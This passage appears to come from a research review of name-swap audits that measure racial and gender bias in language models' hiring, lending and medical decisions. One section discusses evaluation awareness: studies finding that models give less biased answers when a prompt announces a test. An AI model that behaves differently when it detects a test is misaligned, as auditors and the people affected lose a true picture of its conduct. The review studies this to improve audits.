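However, the hobby groups don't rule out that recognising a test had an effect, because the models called those groups fairness tests just as often. Identical text and the appearance of a test always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A tie in a comparison that is obviously a test therefore doesn't show that the model has a hidden preference, or how it would rank two applicants who differ.

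Forbidding ties doesn't solve this problem, because it forces the model to make an arbitrary choice, which can depend on the order of the applications. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes 41,717 comparisons of paired résumés by open models. Forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, meaning that one group was selected at 39% of the other's rate, but the gap came from the format and the order rather than from genuine bias. Lukk's ranking task also didn't allow ties, but some models gave equal ranks anyway. Including those answers barely changed his estimates, so they don't explain the penalty for Asian names, though forced choices in the remaining rankings might have contributed to it.

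Listing order affected even the disguised rankings, where the applications actually differed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

Disguised comparisons can also introduce errors. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 standard deviations under one new wording. The cause was a scheduling mistake that had paired Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Once the analysis compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01. Tests that use identical applications have the great advantage of ruling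 out this mistake.

### How large a gap could remain

Vohra and Ravikiran took the margins for their equivalence tests from Lukk's published effects, using 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For hiring ratings, the 90% confidence interval for the gap between Black and white names reached 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to pass. After seeing that result, the researchers added 600 more groups of applications, and the interval for the combined data reached only 0.052 positions, inside the margin.

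Lukk found a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian names and no clear ranking effect for Black names. The equivalence test compared Black and white names, so it shows that any gap between those groups in hiring was small, but it does not rule out the penalty Lukk reported for Asian names.

The study is less able to rule out a gap in lending and triage. Its ratings in those domains were precise enough to exclude a difference of 0.090 points between Black and white names, but its rankings were not precise enough to exclude a difference of 0.067 positions. The smallest ranking gaps it had an 80% chance of detecting were 0.132 positions in lending, about twice that margin, and 0.232 in triage, about three and a half times. The study could therefore have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either domain.

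The planted controls gave similar results. When Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48 of a gap of 0.50 and 0.19 of a gap of 0.25, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. They also reran Lukk's charity appeals on their five models and found differences in the same directions as his, but both confidence intervals included zero. Something about the charity appeals may therefore produce the reversal, but the rerun is too imprecise to tell.

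### Announcing the test

The clearest evidence that announcing a test can reduce a measured bias comes from an experiment that didn't involve names. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a donation to a bad one. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the prompt didn't mention donations, and each side was tested as the good one. An unbiased model's estimates should therefore fall on the good side half the time.

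The bias score is twice the amount by which the share of answers on the good side exceeds one half. A model with 90% of its answers on that side scores 0.8, about what Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored. For some of the models, Betley and colleagues then began the prompt with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell in almost all of these models. It dropped nearly to zero for Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro began to lean slightly towards the bad cause.

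Because only the announcement changed, this is causal evidence that models can give less biased answers when a prompt says it is a test. That makes a similar effect on name-based bias plausible. But an announcement may work like an instruction to be careful, and a model that only suspects a test might not respond the same way. A bias towards good causes may also be easier or harder to suppress than name-based bias.

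Evidence on unannounced tests is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, adding or removing a model's own remarks about being tested has at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percent depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. Neither finding concerns name bias, but both are reasons not to assume that a model will behave differently when it recognises a test.

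Measured bias can also change for reasons other than a model recognising a test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports little bias in simple hiring prompts but gaps in interview rates of up to 15% in some prompts with realistic company details. That fits the idea that models are more careful when a test is obvious. Yet in one case the bias disappeared when the models explained their reasoning and returned when the prompt told them to be highly selective. A demand for selectivity seems unlikely to make a prompt look less like a test, so it probably changed how the models made the decision.

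A direct experiment on names would present the same disguised applications with and without an announcement that the prompt is a bias test. The applications would differ in quality so that the model could not tie them. A third version would replace the announcement with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to check whether any added text has the same effect. If the gap between names shrank only after the announcement, the result would show that knowing about a test can hide a bias against names. Vohra and Ravikiran's 750 groups of hiring applications, each ranked by five models, gave a standard error of 0.027 positions. If results varied as much between groups in the new experiment, it would need about 1,900 groups in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.067 positions.

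## Name-swap audits of hiring and other decisions, and why their results conflict

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in any of their planned comparisons, but other decision audits have reported clear gaps. Some found that models favour white people, some that they favour Black people, and several that they favour women. Someone could therefore cite different audits to support conflicting claims about bias in language models.

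### The audits of 2023 and 2024

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) presented Discrim-Eval, a test that either states a person's race and gender or suggests them through a name such as Jalen Washington. They had a language model write prompts for 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions, from granting a visa to approving an organ transplant, and gave the prompts to Claude 2.0. Both versions of each prompt also stated the person's age.

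The score compares each group with a 60-year-old white man. It is the difference in log odds, where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If the white man has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1.0 means the other person has a 73% chance.

When prompts stated a person's identity, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. When prompts used names instead, the preference by race was much smaller, and for Black names it was not statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or telling it to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would still turn a 50% chance into about 54%.

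*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a "yes" decision harms the person in two of the 70 scenarios, by blocking their calls or suspending their account. Human raters had checked only 29 of the 70. These two scenarios can't explain the overall result, but they show why people should read every item in a test that a model wrote.

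A second early audit found bias in the opposite direction. *What's in a Name?*, by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, first circulated in 2024 and shares its title with the commentary on name-based software. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 for numbers, such as how much to offer a named person for a bicycle, what starting salary to propose, or how likely someone was to win a chess match. They ran 42 templates 100 times with each of 40 names, for 168,000 responses. Outside the sports questions, white men's names generally got the best numbers and Black women's names the worst. The pattern held across many first names, but every Black name had the surname Washington and every white name the surname Becker, so part of the racial gap could be a reaction to those two surnames.

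An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of an application, without specifying the outcome. They used 300 first names and 820 templates and collected more than two million emails. The gap in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured of six groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points across the models.

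According to the paper's abstract, white men's names had the highest acceptance rate overall and Hispanic men's names the lowest. In the detailed results for the seven job settings that all five models covered, however, white men's names did not come first in any model. Black women's names came first in three models, and Hispanic men's names came last in three models.

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on more than 750,000 prompts with 320 first names. The models chose candidates with white women's names more often than others, and the salaries they recommended for equally qualified candidates differed by up to 5% between demographic groups.

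### The audits since 2025

More recent audits have mostly found either no racial gap or one that favours Black people, and their gender gaps usually favour women.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) applied the same method to 24 other kinds of choice. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japanese, using résumés in the standard Japanese format and the surname Sato for every candidate. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked three questions about the same résumés, but it began as a 2024 thesis and covers older models.

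Two audits focused on race and gender in hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same screening task in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Karvonen and Marks added company details to simple hiring prompts in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) describes a similar attempt to provoke bias in three newer models. Outside hiring, Young and Matthews (2026) had 17 models assess patients in pain in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

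| Audit | Models | Names | Task | Who the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, 2023 | Claude 2.0 | Names with a stated age | Yes or no in 70 kinds of decision | Women and most non-white groups, slightly; no significant effect for Black names |
| Salinas and colleagues, 2024–25 | GPT-4 and five others | 40 | Prices, salaries and forecasts | White people and men, unless the prompt supplied a relevant number |
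| An and colleagues, 2024 | Five, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | 300 | Write an acceptance or rejection | Varied by model; 1.6 to 3.8 points between highest and lowest group |
| Nghiem and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B | 320 | Hiring and salary | White women in hiring; salaries up to 5% apart |
| Karvonen and Marks, 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and others | Black and white, male and female | Interview or not | Black people and women, by up to 12 points, once prompts had realistic details |
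| Rozado, 2026, on CVs | 22 | 220 | Choose one of two CVs | Women, 56.9% to 43.1% |
| Rozado, 2026, on other decisions | 20 | Common names for each group | Choose one of two people | Women, 54.1% to 45.9%, for desirable outcomes; no clear ethnic gap |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues, 2026 | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | Score from 1 to 10 | Women, by 0.16 points |
| Gerszberg and colleagues, 2026 | Seven, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | 50 | Qualification, hiring and pay | Women for hiring, men for pay |
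| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | 14, released 2023–2026 | Lists from two field experiments | Call back or not | From white names by 2.1 points to Black names by 3.0 |
| *Minimal But Conditional*, 2026 | Three | Signals of race, gender and age | Evaluate a résumé | Very small effects of race and gender |
| Young and Matthews, 2026 | 17 | 16 full names, 80 first names | Pain score and opioid decision | No difference that survived correction across the study |

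These audits differ in so many ways that comparing any two of them can't show which difference matters. Audits that changed one factor and kept the rest the same provide better evidence. At least one audit has done this for each of five factors: model generation, hiring context, comparison format, outcome measure and the amount of evidence about the person. These factors may explain why one audit disagrees with another, but that is still an inference.

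### Model generation

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on a field experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters published in 2022, in which 108 large American companies called back applicants with white names 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. To test language models, Gao and colleagues created four pairs of fictional applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first name and surname.

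In the prompt, the model was a hiring manager who had to decide, yes or no and without explanation, whether to give an applicant a phone screen. The prompt included the employer, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by one applicant's profile. All 14 models received the same prompt, with the sampling temperature set to zero.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of those pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named applicants. No later model significantly favoured white names.

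| Model | White minus Black callback rate (points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (May 2023) | 2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | −0.61 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) | −0.14 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B (November 2024) | −0.16 | No |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | Yes |
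| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | Not after correction for 14 tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | Not after correction for 14 tests |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gpt-oss-120b | Below zero | No |

The first three rows show OpenAI's models moving from a preference for white names to a smaller preference for Black names, and then to no detectable gap. The gender results changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 other models with gender results significantly favoured women. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini again showed no clear gap.

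The audit found no gap in GPT-5.4 mini, and its size makes this more informative than most null results. Even if the model's answers had differed within pairs as often as those of Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent of the later models, the 95% interval for the gap would run only from about −0.6 to 0.4 points. But Gao and colleagues turned off the model's hidden reasoning, so the result may not apply to a product that leaves it on.

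The precision of the other results is less certain. Gao and colleagues allowed for similarities between applications to the same posting, but not for differences between names. If the lists had 20 names per race, and callback rates varied between names of the same race with a standard deviation of 1 point, that variation alone would give the gap between races a standard error of 0.32 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap would still be about six standard errors from zero, but GPT-4o mini's would be less than two. The reversal from 2.12 would still be convincing, but the evidence would be too weak to claim that GPT-4o mini favours Black names in general.

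Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected an earlier bias and then became better at producing neutral answers. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other audits complicate this explanation. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured Black people when the prompt stated their race. The two Llama models are four months apart, but one is almost nine times as large as the other, so size could explain their different results just as well as age.

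Salinas and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the conflict is not simply a difference between older and newer models. They also gave the same prompts to models of different ages. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all tended to disadvantage Black people and women when answering their advice questions, and the oldest model was not generally the most biased. Newer models may therefore have stopped favouring white applicants in yes-or-no screening while still suggesting lower prices to Black sellers. This is an inference across studies, because neither audit gave its models both tasks.

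Whatever caused the changes, an audit result applies only to the model version tested. If an employer had audited a screening tool like this one on GPT-3.5 Turbo and then switched to GPT-4o mini, the audit report would have shown the gap in the wrong direction. Most of the 2024 evidence that models disfavour Black or Hispanic applicants comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Llama models, and is now mainly of historical interest. Even the 2026 audit was partly out of date when it appeared in June, because OpenAI had published its card for GPT-5.5 in April.

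Settings can matter as much as versions. Young and Matthews found that turning on reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made it offer opioids 9 to 13 points less often. In prompts that stated the patient's identity, it also shifted the gap in offers between Black women and white men by 11 points in the women's favour, though that shift was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An audit report should therefore give the exact version and settings, and the employer should repeat the audit when either changes.

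### Company details and selective hiring

Karvonen and Marks started with simple prompts, where earlier researchers had found that telling the model not to discriminate removed most bias. They changed the names on real IT résumés and added one of four such instructions. With these prompts, the gaps were close to zero.

Then they kept the instructions against discrimination in the prompt and added text an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6–9%. Across the experiments, the difference in interview rates reached 12% when averaged over the four instructions, and 15% for some individual instructions.

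Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which a model might read as a hint about whom to hire. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning also did not help detect the problem. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

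Finding no gap between names with a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence that a hiring product treats them alike. Suppose a vendor tests the office-clerk prompt with an instruction against discrimination and finds no gap between Emily and Lakisha. An employer then adds two paragraphs about the company and a rule to interview only the top 10%. The vendor hasn't tested the employer's version, which could produce a gap of 10 points.

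Context doesn't always produce a gap, though. *Minimal But Conditional* reports that the effects of race and gender stayed very small when the researcher weakened the candidates, made the prompt more casual and added language about cultural fit. The researcher had first confirmed that the models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, so the null result didn't come from models ignoring the résumés. By contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the language of job postings can trigger bias in open-weight models.

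The newer models in *Minimal But Conditional* may respond less to context, or the paper's additions to its prompts may have differed in a way that mattered. Only rerunning the 2025 prompts on newer models could separate these explanations. Karvonen and Marks also left out detailed job descriptions, which most employers would include, so their "realistic" prompts are only somewhat closer to actual use. An employer can avoid the question by testing the full prompt it intends to use and retesting after any change.

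### One candidate or two

Rozado provides the best test of comparison format because he had models judge the same CVs both in pairs and one at a time. When the models had to choose between a man and a woman, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and the preference was statistically significant in all 22 models. When they rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher.

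The baseline for the 56.9% is 50%, because each pair of CVs appeared twice with the names swapped, and a model that always chose the better CV would choose the woman exactly half the time. The models chose the woman both times more often than they chose the man both times, by about 14% of all pairs. In most of the remaining pairs, the CV or its position determined the choice.

A rating from 1 to 10 can hide a small preference because two similar CVs often get the same number. A forced choice turns even a slight preference into a decision. The result fits Marcuzzi and colleagues' finding that models show larger gaps when they must choose between groups, although their prompts mostly used group labels instead of names.

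Rating résumés separately doesn't always remove the gap. When Hoffstedde and colleagues had models score one résumé at a time, those with women's names still scored 0.162 points higher on a 10-point scale (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203). A difference this small would not affect most applicants, but it could decide who gets an interview among those just below a cut-off. The gap was statistically significant in all five models except Llama 3.3 70B, and it almost disappeared when the researchers removed the names.

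Their interval is probably too narrow if it is meant to cover Japanese names in general. The analysis allowed for differences between the 12 pairs of names, but anything the two names in a pair share cancels out of the gender gap. The analysis left out variation between individual names of the same gender, which does affect the gap.

Format can therefore explain some of the difference between Rozado's large gender gap and the small gaps in single-résumé audits. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) notes that most hiring audits have scored résumés individually. Those audits could miss preferences that appear when an employer asks a model to choose from a shortlist. But format can't explain why Salinas and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues about race, because both teams asked about one person at a time.

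### Hiring, pay and other outcomes

A model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on another. Gerszberg and colleagues gave models 120 real résumés with common men's and women's names and asked, in separate prompts, how qualified the person was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired and were generally rated more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap was small, at less than 3 cents on the dollar with all industries combined.

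An auditor would have reported a bias against men from the hiring questions alone and a bias against women from the pay questions alone. This difference may partly explain why Salinas and colleagues, who asked for prices and salaries, found the traditional pattern of disadvantage, while many audits of yes-or-no decisions found the reverse. Models may have learned from text that women and Black people are paid less, and may use that to predict what someone will accept. None of these audits tested that explanation.

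Rozado's second study varied whether being chosen was good or bad for the person. When the file stated gender as well as giving a name that suggested it, models chose women 56.4% of the time for desirable outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 48.7% of the time for undesirable ones, such as a layoff or an eviction. A model that simply tended to pick women's names would have chosen women more often than men for undesirable outcomes too. When the name alone suggested gender, the rate at which models chose women for desirable outcomes fell to 54.1%.

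The only desirable outcomes without a significant gender gap were the two medical ones, emergency treatment and organ transplants. That fits the results of Young and Matthews, who had models rate a patient's pain and decide on painkillers. In 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference from the rating for a white man was 0.17 points on a 0–10 pain scale. The opioid results were less certain. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often models offered an opioid.

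The few differences that remained significant after correction within a single model all favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. As with Claude 2.0, stating the patient's race sometimes produced a clear effect where a name did not.

A model can also influence a hiring decision by summarising résumés for whoever makes it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem and colleagues analysed almost a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the name left the facts in the summaries largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulation where another model made the hiring decision, this variation made outcomes less stable without consistently helping or hurting one group. An audit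 that compared only average hiring rates could miss this effect.

### How much the file says about the person

A model may rely more on the name when a prompt contains little other relevant evidence. Salinas and colleagues tested this with three versions of each question. In one scenario, a user wanted to buy a bicycle from a named person. The first version gave no details about the bicycle, the second gave its make, model and year, and the third added an estimated value of $500. Without details, GPT-4 suggested lower offers to sellers with Black names. With the estimated value, its offers were nearly identical for all groups. Adding a similar figure also removed the gaps in most of the other scenarios.

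Details without a number reduced the gaps less reliably. They narrowed the gaps for bicycles and cars but created a racial gap for houses. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood, so adding detail can also prompt stereotyped assumptions.

The number may also reduce differences between names because models simply copy it. Young and Matthews found in a pilot study that when a case included the patient's own pain rating, two of four models repeated that rating in every response and the other two did so in most. A model that copies a number will treat everyone given that number alike, even if it would treat them differently without it. A car buyer who always gives the model a guide price can rely on the equal result, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores names.

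The applicant's stated qualifications matter too. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates in An and colleagues' results.

| What the prompt said about the applicant | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Highly qualified | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Somewhat qualified | 9.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
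| Not qualified | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The names mattered most when the prompt was vague about the applicant. Mistral accepted 52.8% of "somewhat qualified" applicants with white men's names and 42.9% of those with white women's names. For "highly qualified" applicants, the rates were 98.46% and 98.47%.

Some of this is arithmetic, because an acceptance rate near 100% has little room to rise. The odds of acceptance are about 1.5 times as high at 52.8% as at 42.9%, and the same change in odds would raise a rate of 98.5% by only half a point. The observed difference of 0.01 points is much smaller than that, so clear evidence of ability seems to have reduced the influence of the name itself.

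An audit in which nearly everyone gets a yes can hide a preference that would matter in a competitive pool. In Young and Matthews' clinician-written cases, 9 of the 17 model configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for any other group to do better. A rule to accept only the top 10% makes such a preference easier to detect if it moves more applicants close to the borderline. That may be one reason the rule brought back the gap in Karvonen and Marks' experiment. But the rule can also be too strict. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under it, so the researchers had to use an older version. Auditors should report the overall acceptance rate next to the gap, and include applicants near the borderline.

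### Chance

Chance can't explain the largest results. Rozado's 56.9% comes from more than 30,000 decisions, and the same pattern appeared in every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for white names is far larger than its standard error. Chance better explains small gaps and patterns that appear only after a researcher divides the data many ways.

The smallest spread in acceptance rates in An and colleagues' audit was 1.6 points, for Llama 2 70B, which wrote 8,000 emails per group. If the model had treated all six groups alike, the highest and lowest rates would still have differed by a little over 1 point on average, by chance. *FAIRE* (2025) splits its résumé scores by profession, and names that raise scores in one field can lower them in another. GPT-4o, for instance, scored résumés with men's names 0.16 points above the originals in business development and 0.06 points below them in human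 resources. With so many small comparisons, some of these reversals would occur even if names made no difference.

A single name with unusual ratings can make a model look consistently biased. In Young and Matthews' first study, Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for all seven other groups than for white men, but the study used only two names for white men, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker's and only 0.010 above Todd Walsh's.

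Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated the same prompt with a different random seed. Changing the patient's identity as well usually raised that rate by less than one percentage point. The choice of model affected answers far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

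## Evidence from real users, real applicants and tools in use

The decision audits were simulations. Researchers wrote nearly all the prompts, and nobody got or lost a job because of the results. Companies that run AI products have records of what real users asked and which applicants advanced. OpenAI has used its records to test how ChatGPT responds to names, and New York City requires some employers to publish outcome data on their hiring tools.

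### Real ChatGPT requests under different names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent between late 2023 and January 2024. They removed personal details and had OpenAI's models answer the prompts again under different user names. ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory, which may contain a note such as "User's name is Ashley", or from custom instructions, a profile the user writes. At the time, it had the user's name in about 15% of chats.

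A language model checked 11.4 million prompts against 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and about 30% fitted one of them. The researchers kept up to 20,000 prompts per task, plus a random sample of 100,000 prompts of every kind. They used 30 names to test for gender bias and the 320 names from Nghiem and colleagues to test for racial bias. The six models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

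GPT-4o graded the replies. Its input was a prompt and two unlabelled replies, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. It judged whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. For example, one user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving the education projects to a woman and the engineering projects to a man would count as a stereotype.

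A pair of responses can also match a stereotype by chance. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the matching ones, so a model that ignores names scores zero on average.

On random prompts, every model scored below 0.1%, or one pair in 1,000. Open-ended tasks produced the most stereotypes. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% when writing stories, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers found no significant differences between genders or races in the accuracy, clarity or other qualities of the replies.

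A rate below 0.1% is tiny for any one user but can still affect many users. Among 100 million chats, 15 million would include a name. At a rate of 0.1%, about 15,000 of those chats would have had a stereotypically different reply if the user's name had been of the other gender. No user could notice this, because each sees only one reply.

Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. OpenAI's software introduces custom instructions with a warning that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the difference. Outside researchers can imitate custom instructions through the API but could not fully imitate memory, so their tests might find only about half the bias in the product.

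Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 sets of prompts, mostly from tasks chosen because they showed bias, stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as frequent before this stage as after it. For the prompt "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about adults and infants and gave Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version answered 11 for both. This comparison works somewhat like a planted control, because it shows the method can detect a larger bias when one is present.

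### How well the grader agreed with people

To check GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers had crowd workers rate gender stereotyping in 50 pairs of replies to public prompts. They ran similar checks for race, with raters from both groups being compared.

| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
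| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o generally flagged fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but the table makes that result less reassuring. GPT-4o may have missed racial stereotypes that people would notice, or flagged differences that people consider harmless. Eloundou and colleagues report that grader models from other companies did not agree with people substantially better. Yet for Hispanic names, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, twice that of GPT-4o. That difference is uncertain because there were so few pairs, but it suggests that one grader may not be enough.

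Even the gender check can't confirm a rate as low as 0.1%. The researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the full range of GPT-4o's ratings, so extreme cases were far more common than in ordinary chats. If GPT-4o missed a stereotype in one of every 500 ordinary pairs, the true rate could be about 0.3%, and checking 50 pairs would probably not reveal the error.

### What the replayed prompts leave out

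The study comes close to sampling prompts from actual use, which is the remedy for unrepresentative templates. But it used only the first message of each chat. The researchers could not replay a whole conversation under another name because a different first reply could lead the user to ask something else. Small differences might grow over a long chat or disappear when the user clarifies the request.

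Changing the name also leaves the user's writing unchanged, so the test misses any difference in how the model responds to dialect or style. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described lower English proficiency or less education. Their own prompts were all in English and came from paying subscribers, who may not resemble other users. The researchers also could not tell how stereotyped replies affected users.

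Because the prompts are private, outsiders can repeat the method but not the study. OpenAI has replaced the six models with newer ones, so the 2024 figures may not describe its current products. Tonneau and colleagues found more recently that the race a name suggests hardly affected GPT-5.2, but their finding covers only three kinds of advice.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They used the 801 applications that had both a résumé and a recorded video interview, which software transcribed. As far as they knew, the district did not use AI to assess applicants, so they built their own screening tool. Its language model read the job requirements, résumé and transcript, summarised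 the applicant's qualifications, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

Next, they made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They drew the names from North Carolina voter records, with 20 full names per group. They also changed pronouns and titles, replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, and removed clues such as a mention of a husband. The test therefore measures the combined effect of several identity signals, not names alone. When asked, the models usually identified the intended race and gender, in most cases more than 90% of the time.

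The 2025 version of the paper, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-white applicants. In its supplement, which covers 11 models, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs. Allowing for differences between individual names barely changed the estimates.

The pattern also persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, so the other models may be more sensitive to these changes. Like Gao and colleagues, Gaebler and colleagues suspect that training meant to correct bias caused the preferences, but neither team tested this.

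### Why the impact ratios were imprecise

Gaebler and colleagues also used impact ratios to measure how applicants fared when their applications were left unaltered. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

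The result depended on the lowest rating the researchers chose to count as a selection. When only a 5 counted, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, though all the differences had wide margins of error. When a 4 was enough, it selected white applicants more often, and when a 3 was enough, it selected the groups at about the same rate.

The pool of 801 applicants was too small to rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, even if every group had received top ratings at the same rate. It included about 360 Black, 312 white and 80 Hispanic applicants. If a quarter of each group received the top rating, the Black–white ratio would be 1.00, with a 95% interval from about 0.77 to 1.30. The interval for the Hispanic–white ratio would run from 0.65 to 1.53. Keeping the whole interval above the rule's threshold of 0.8 would take about 460 applicants in each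 group.

The name-swap test is more precise than an impact ratio because it compares versions of the same application. An impact ratio compares groups of different people, so a few strong applicants can change the result.

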